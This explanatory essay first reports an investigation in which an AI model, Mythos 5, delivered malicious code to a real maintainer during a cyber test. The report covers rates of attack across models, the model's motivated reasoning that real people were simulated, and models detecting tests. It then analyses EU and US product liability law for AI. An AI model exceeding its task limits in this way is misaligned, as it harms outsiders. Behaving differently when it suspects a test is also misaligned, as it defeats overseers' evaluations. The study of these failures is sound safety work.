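Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI replayed part of the worst run to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They shared findings with Anthropic, which published its own analysis.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from there. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. The model being tested continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI model simulated the responses to its commands so that nothing it did reached the internet. The researchers ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels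 of clarification, for 225 runs per model.

Separately, the researchers stopped the model at the same point and asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. But when it was allowed to continue the task, the clarifications did not change how often it attacked. With all 16 in place, it attacked in every run. Only an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had much effect, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

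This is evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, like a person who believes a fire alarm is a drill. If a lack of information had caused the attack, supplying the information should have prevented it. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" because all the model's arguments were for continuing. It often argued that the challenge must have a solution, so the only route it had found must be part of the challenge. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although the date was correct.

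Other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. Of the seven in the main comparison, only the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5 and two other Claude models.

The replay is an imperfect reconstruction of what happened in July. The original summary called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones even in the runs without clarifications, so no model received exactly the same input as Mythos 5 had. The replay also began with the attack half prepared, so it shows what Mythos 5 tends to do at that point, but not how likely it was to get there. The researchers counted both preparing the attack and carrying it out as "continuing the attack".

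A replay can show that a model tends to behave a certain way, but not what caused a single event. If a model attacks in all 25 runs from the same starting point, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of attack from that point is at least 89 per cent, and nobody could reasonably call the attack a fluke. We still would not know which part of its training made it behave that way, or whether its behaviour in the live run depended on some detail that the simulator left out.

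### A hundred other scenarios

A single incident might depend on peculiarities of one software project, so Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge and gave the model a permitted target. The researchers counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not go through with an attack, they classified the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

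| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
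| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The researchers built the scenarios around the circumstances of the incident, so the 60 per cent figure does not mean that Mythos 5 attacks strangers in most hacking tests. The differences between models are more informative than the absolute figures.

The right-hand column makes the zeros less reassuring. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable version with the same inclinations might deliver one, and the rate did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the test ended.

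### What zero failures in 300 runs can prove

Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, but that doesn't mean its true rate is zero. If a model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 per cent and n is 300, this comes to about 5 per cent. A model that fails once in a hundred runs would therefore pass the whole test about one time in twenty, so the result is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with failure rates up to about 1 per cent. At that rate, a company running 20,000 such agents at once should expect 200 attacks.

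The 300 runs were also not fully independent, because they were 100 scenarios run three times each. If a model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats add nothing. Runs in which the model suspects its conduct is being tested may also add little. The table gives the highest failure rate consistent with zero observed failures. The 80 per cent figure in it is invented.

| Assumption | Runs that count | Highest rate consistent with no failures |
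|---|---|---|
| All runs are independent and informative | 300 | 1.0% |
| Repeats of a scenario always agree | 100 | 3.0% |
| The model suspects a test in 80% of runs, and those are uninformative | 60 | 4.9% |
| Both of the above | 20 | 13.9% |

Even the highest of these is far below 60 per cent, so Opus 5.5 almost certainly behaves better than Mythos 5 in this kind of scenario, but the data do not show that it is safe enough to run unsupervised.

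### Models that suspect a test

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. The model may behave worse than it would in real use if it concludes that its surroundings are simulated and nothing it does can hurt anyone, or better if it concludes that the test is about its own conduct.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of the first. In 89 per cent of its runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its rate of 32 per cent is hard to apply to the real world. The attacks were still outside its instructions, and in July Mythos 5 called real people simulated, so a model's statement that nothing is real is a poor excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning contains such a statement.

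The Claude models that succeeded Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

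Comparing runs with and without signs of suspicion would help a little, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence because they do not depend on how convincing a simulation is. But attacks of this kind are presumably so rare in ordinary use that measuring their rate would take a very large number of records.

### Was a safer design available in July?

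A plaintiff would like to present Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5 as the reasonable alternative design. If Mythos 5 attacks in 60 per cent of simulated runs and a successor in 0.3 per cent, and those rates carry over to the live test, the successor would have avoided about 199 of every 200 attacks, far more than the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases requires. But the successors' suspicion of tests casts doubt on whether the rates carry over.

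Both models came out after Mythos 5, and a design that exists in October may not have been feasible in July. Anthropic may have developed new training methods in between or learned from the incident, or it may already have had the methods and not applied them to Mythos 5. The test results cannot settle which of these happened, though Anthropic's training records would. A court applying Rule 407 might also exclude a later model if the plaintiff offered it as a repair.

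The other models in AISI's July runs already existed, so they avoid the problem of timing. They broke the limits once in 79 attempts at the same challenge, on the real internet. But a less capable model may lack the skill to attack, just as it lacks the skill to solve the challenge. A plaintiff would need a model that could do Mythos 5's legitimate work while respecting the limits, and the published totals do not identify one.

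Changes to the test would have been easier. Anthropic notes that AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests. That change requires no advance in training and was plainly possible in July. An explicit prohibition would have been easier still. In the replay, it cut attacks from 25 of 25 runs to 3 of 25. With so few runs, though, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, and the researchers put the prohibition in the summary rather than the original instructions.

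Both changes were AISI's to make, not Anthropic's. A maker in Anthropic's position could say that the tester removed the safeguards and connected the model to the internet. A critic could reply that a model able to hack should respect the limits of its task wherever it runs, and that government testers are foreseeable users. Restricting internet access also has a drawback, since the test then shows less about what the model could do for a criminal who is online.

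None of the investigations examined training, where most of the design decisions were made. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was unsound, but they had no access to the training data or rewards. According to The Decoder, METR has called for outside investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedy addresses the cause, and accepts that this could take weeks or months. Investigators can use a replay to identify which behaviour to look for, but to connect that behaviour with a design decision, they would need the model retrained with that decision changed, which only the developer can do.

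## The EU Product Liability Directive: who bears the cost of not knowing

Sometimes nobody can explain why a trained model did what it did, and a court still has to decide who loses. In American courts it is usually the injured person, who has the burden of proof. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) moves part of that burden to the maker. It replaces a directive of 1985 and applies to products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.)

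### Software as a product

American courts still argue about whether an app is a product. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. Its preamble adds that this covers AI systems and software that people use over the internet, and that an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. The preamble is not binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

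The preamble also excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book, which raises the same difficulty Judge Conway faced with Character.AI. A chatbot is software, but a court might regard a harmful sentence it writes as information. A claimant could reply that the preamble says software can cause damage "through its execution", and that a chatbot writes its sentences by executing.

Only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or damage to reputation. Hugging Face could not have used it because it is a company, and Mark Walters could not have used it over a false accusation generated by ChatGPT because reputational damage is excluded.

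The directive covers some models that nobody has sold. It applies to a product whose first use in the EU is commercial, even if it was never on the market, and it counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. A person injured by a company's unreleased model might therefore have a claim, though the company could dispute whether a safety test is commercial use.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

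Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but the standard is what the public is entitled to expect, which may be more than people have learned to expect from unreliable software. The claimant does not have to propose an alternative design, but the court may well hear about one because it must consider all the circumstances.

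The listed circumstances include foreseeable use, the effect of connected products, and "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A broad reading would make the maker of any learned system liable for harm from its unexpected behaviour, but the factor fits best where a system keeps learning in use. Many chatbots run on a model that changes only when the company updates it. Such a model can still behave unexpectedly when given an unfamiliar input, and a court would have to decide whether it had "developed" that behaviour.

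Warnings help makers less than they do in the United States. Under the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This would be a problem for a proposal like Geistfeld's, in which an adequate warning changes what consumers expect. Article 15 also prevents companies from excluding their liability by contract. Courts may consider a recall, but a recall does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

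Under Article 13, a third party's fault does not reduce a maker's liability. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. Under the directive, it would have owed the victims the whole amount and had to seek a contribution from the driver.

### Getting the maker's evidence

In many European countries, people who sue a company have had few ways to obtain its documents. Article 9 lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps when the evidence is a huge collection of logs.

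The preamble adds that a maker may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. A court could probably order a list of every recorded case in which a model made the same error, but probably not a new experiment, such as retraining the model without a suspect reward.

National laws may differ on whether courts can order newly compiled documents. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, reported in June 2026 that Denmark's draft expressly allowed such orders. Finland's draft limited orders to the way a company presents existing evidence.

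### When a court presumes a defect

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 lists situations in which the court presumes one of these, and the maker may try to rebut the presumption.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Difficulty with a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| The maker did not disclose evidence as required | A defect | The useful evidence may not exist yet |
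| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | A defect | Few rules specify how a model must behave |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect | People may disagree about the right behaviour |
| The product is defective, and this harm is typical of the defect | The causal link | There may be few similar cases |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of them is likely, or both | Nobody has defined "likely" |

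The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A driverless car that runs into a parked truck in clear weather is a similar case. A medical system that misses a tumour many specialists would also have missed is not, even though its answer was wrong.

A rule that requires a product to keep logs counts as a mandatory safety rule, so a maker that left out a required log may face a presumption of defect. Claimants can rely on such a rule only once it is in force. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that a recent package cut back the EU's AI Act and delayed a core part of it.

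The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult is the one most clearly written with AI in mind. The preamble mentions machine learning as a complex technology and gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have "to explain the inner workings of an AI system". The claimant has to argue that proof is too difficult but does not have to prove that difficulty.

By American standards, this concession may be smaller than it looks. According to the preamble, national law often requires "a high degree of probability", whereas American civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. If European judges interpret "likely" to mean more likely than not, claimants in complex cases will face roughly the same standard of proof under Article 10 as American plaintiffs ordinarily do.

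The threshold for "excessive" difficulty may also vary between countries. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from another law firm, reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording. Those proposals may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids countries to adopt stricter or more lenient rules.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

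Article 11 of the directive comes closest to excusing an unavoidable accident. Under its development risk defence, a maker is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a maker cannot rely on having missed a published paper.

The development risk defence covers only defects that nobody could have found. It would not cover the rabies vaccine in comment k, which had a known danger that its makers could not remove. A company that knows its language model invents facts cannot use the defence either, however hard the problem is to solve. The company would have to argue under Article 7 that the public is not entitled to expect a model that never errs.

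Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how broadly the court describes the defect. "Sometimes recommends the wrong dose" is discoverable in almost any medical model, while "doubles the dose after this sequence of readings" may be discoverable only by trying that sequence. Anyone with access to a model can in principle try any input, so a strict court could hold that testing would have revealed every such defect, which would make the defence almost useless for software. It seems more sensible to ask whether the testing methods known at the time would probably have found the problem.

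Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended on what people could have known when the product went into circulation. The new defence also depends on what they could have known while the product was still in the manufacturer's control, which includes any time when the manufacturer could supply updates.

Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027. In March 2028 researchers publish a test that exposes a flaw, and that June the flaw injures someone. Under the old rule, as in most American courts, the company could argue that nobody could have found the flaw at release. Under the new rule, that argument probably fails if the company could still update the model in June. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps that control until it retires the model.

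Makers have a separate defence if the defect arose after release, but Article 11 removes it when the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a company that could have supplied a safety update and did not may have to pay for the resulting damage.

Countries that excluded the development risk defence under the old rules may continue to do so. To exclude it for the first time, a country must limit the change to specific kinds of product and justify it on public interest grounds. Finland, which has long excluded the defence, plans to continue. Inside Privacy lists nine countries that chose to keep it: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some of them make exceptions, such as Hungary for medicines and Germany for genetic engineering.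 Luxembourg also excluded the defence under the old directive, but in August 2026 Reed Smith knew of no public progress there on the new one.

### Which countries are ready?

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia) and twelve with draft legislation. Baird (2026) listed the same three in September. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian who builds software tools. Austria had published a draft but still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

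At least four countries are therefore ready, and some others will almost certainly be late. Because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, someone injured in a country that is late would generally have to sue under the old national law. Judges would interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as the old law's wording allowed.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development, which would include incidents like those of July 2026. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The AI Act regulates companies but does not give injured people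 a general right to compensation.

### American proposals and a California law

The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025), known as the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

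Under the bill, a claimant alleging a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". That presumably means a design so dangerous and of so little value that nobody should sell it. The bill would also add a version of the malfunction doctrine to federal law, which would apply unless something other than a defect was the sole cause of the accident. This is weaker than the European presumption because a jury may decline to infer a defect, whereas a European court must apply the presumption unless the maker rebuts it.

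The bill is less clear about whether a strict liability claim requires proof of an alternative design. One clause makes a developer liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if the developer took all possible care. The clause on alternative designs refers to a different claim, for failure to take reasonable care, so a claimant could argue that it does not apply to strict liability. A developer would answer that the requirement covers "any liability action" over a dangerous design. The bill also lets states keep stronger protections, which might preserve tests that are easier for claimants to meet, such as Florida's.

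In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, offered state legislatures a model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which has no force until a state adopts it. The bill would declare the most capable general-purpose AI models to be products and keep the existing kinds of defect. Courts would also consider how well the developer had tested the model and whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what it was doing. Developers could not defeat a claim just by showing that they had followed the industry's best practice.

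Under the model bill, developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, a court could assume the records would have hurt the developer's case. This resembles the European presumption after a failure to disclose, but the bill also specifies which records developers must keep.

The model bill would also prevent a developer from arguing in its defense that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. California already has a narrower rule. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a company can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. In many cases, that argument will rely on the same evidence as the barred one.

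Senators took up liability again in autumn 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by members of both parties to make developers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse, including cyberattacks by rogue agents. These proposals have not changed the law. Criminal liability would also require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than civil liability does.

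### One injury under three sets of rules

Suppose a patient with diabetes wears an insulin pump whose trained software sets her dose. One night the pump delivers twice her usual dose. Her blood sugar falls, and she has a seizure and breaks her arm. She had exercised hard and drunk wine that evening, either of which can lower blood sugar. The log records the pump's readings and doses, but nobody can say why the software doubled the dose. The maker can still update the pump remotely.

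| Question | EU directive | AI LEAD Act, if passed | Ordinary law in a US state that requires an alternative design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove a defect? | The patient, unless the court presumes one | The patient, usually by showing a safer design | The patient, usually by showing a safer design |
| Can the accident itself be enough? | Yes, if the malfunction was obvious | The jury may infer a defect | The jury may infer a defect in many states |
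| Who must prove what caused the seizure? | The patient, unless the court presumes the link | The patient | The patient |
| Who must prove what people could have known? | The maker, for as long as it could update the pump | The patient, for the time of sale | Usually the patient, for the time of sale |
| How does she get the maker's records? | A court order, once her claim is plausible | Pre-trial discovery | Pre-trial discovery |

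In Europe, she might not be able to show an obvious malfunction, because insulin needs vary from night to night, though a tenfold dose would be much clearer. She would probably argue that proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely, using the log to show that nothing in her readings justified more insulin. Since low blood sugar is typical of an overdose, the court could then presume that the defect caused her seizure. The maker would have to show that the exercise and wine would have caused the seizure even at her usual dose.

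According to the preamble, courts should be able to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, particularly for devices such as life-sustaining medical equipment. A judgment in another patient's case could therefore help her and everyone else whose pump runs the same software version.

In the United States, her best argument may be that the maker should have capped how far the software could depart from her usual dose. Like the tenant poisoned by the heating agent, she could propose this safeguard without explaining the trained model. The maker would reply that a cap could leave her blood sugar too high on nights when she needs more insulin. If the jury thought the cap worthwhile, she might win as easily as in Europe. (Federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have gone through the strictest form of federal approval, so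 an ordinary American suit could fail before anyone considered the design.)

The rules differ more if the dose was within her normal range but wrong for that night. A cap would not have stopped it, so in the United States she would probably have to propose different training or software and show that it would have chosen a lower dose. In Europe she would not need to design a better model, but an ordinary-looking dose is weak evidence that a defect is likely. She would also need evidence from the maker's files, such as a cluster of similar incidents. The presumption therefore helps most when the failure looks suspicious and no simple safeguard would have prevented it.

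The Future of Life Institute's bill would not help her at all, because it excludes models built for a single, well-defined task.

### Does a presumption turn liability into insurance?

Critics can argue that if courts presume a defect whenever an accident is too complex to explain, the maker would in effect be an insurer, paying for injuries its product did not cause and passing the cost on to its customers. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has raised a related concern and asked the Commission for guidance on how to interpret the presumptions.

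The usual argument for presuming a defect is that makers hold the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's bill refers to developers' "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data and test results, and the directive's preamble says manufacturers are better informed. This is a good reason to presume a defect when a maker withholds its records. It is a weaker reason when a defect is excessively difficult to prove, because that presumption applies even after the maker has disclosed its evidence, and the maker may not know whether the product was defective either.

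A better reason for the presumption in those cases is that the maker can produce new evidence. It can rerun the model, retrain it with one change, or design the next version to record more, and the patient can do none of this. If ignorance costs the maker money, it has a reason to investigate. But some accidents will remain unexplained after any affordable investigation, and the presumption works like insurance for those.

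How often that happens depends on what courts mean by "likely". Suppose a pump's users suffer 100 injuries, and the evidence gives each user the same chance that a defect was responsible. (The figures are invented, and the maker has not rebutted any claim.)

| Chance that a defect caused each injury | Chance the court requires | Users who recover | Paid although no defect caused the injury | Unpaid although a defect caused it |
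|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 60% | More than 50% | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 30% | More than 50% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 30% | 25% | 100 | 70 | 0 |

If there is a 60 per cent chance that the defect caused each injury, lowering the standard of proof from 90 per cent to just over half reduces the number of wrong results in 100 cases from 60 to 40. If the chance is 30 per cent, lowering the standard to 25 per cent raises the number from 30 to 70. The insurance objection is therefore strong against a court that treats a modest possibility as "likely", and much weaker against one that requires better than even odds. Even then, the maker would wrongly pay 40 users in the 60 per cent case, unless it could show from logs or replays which users would have been injured anyway.
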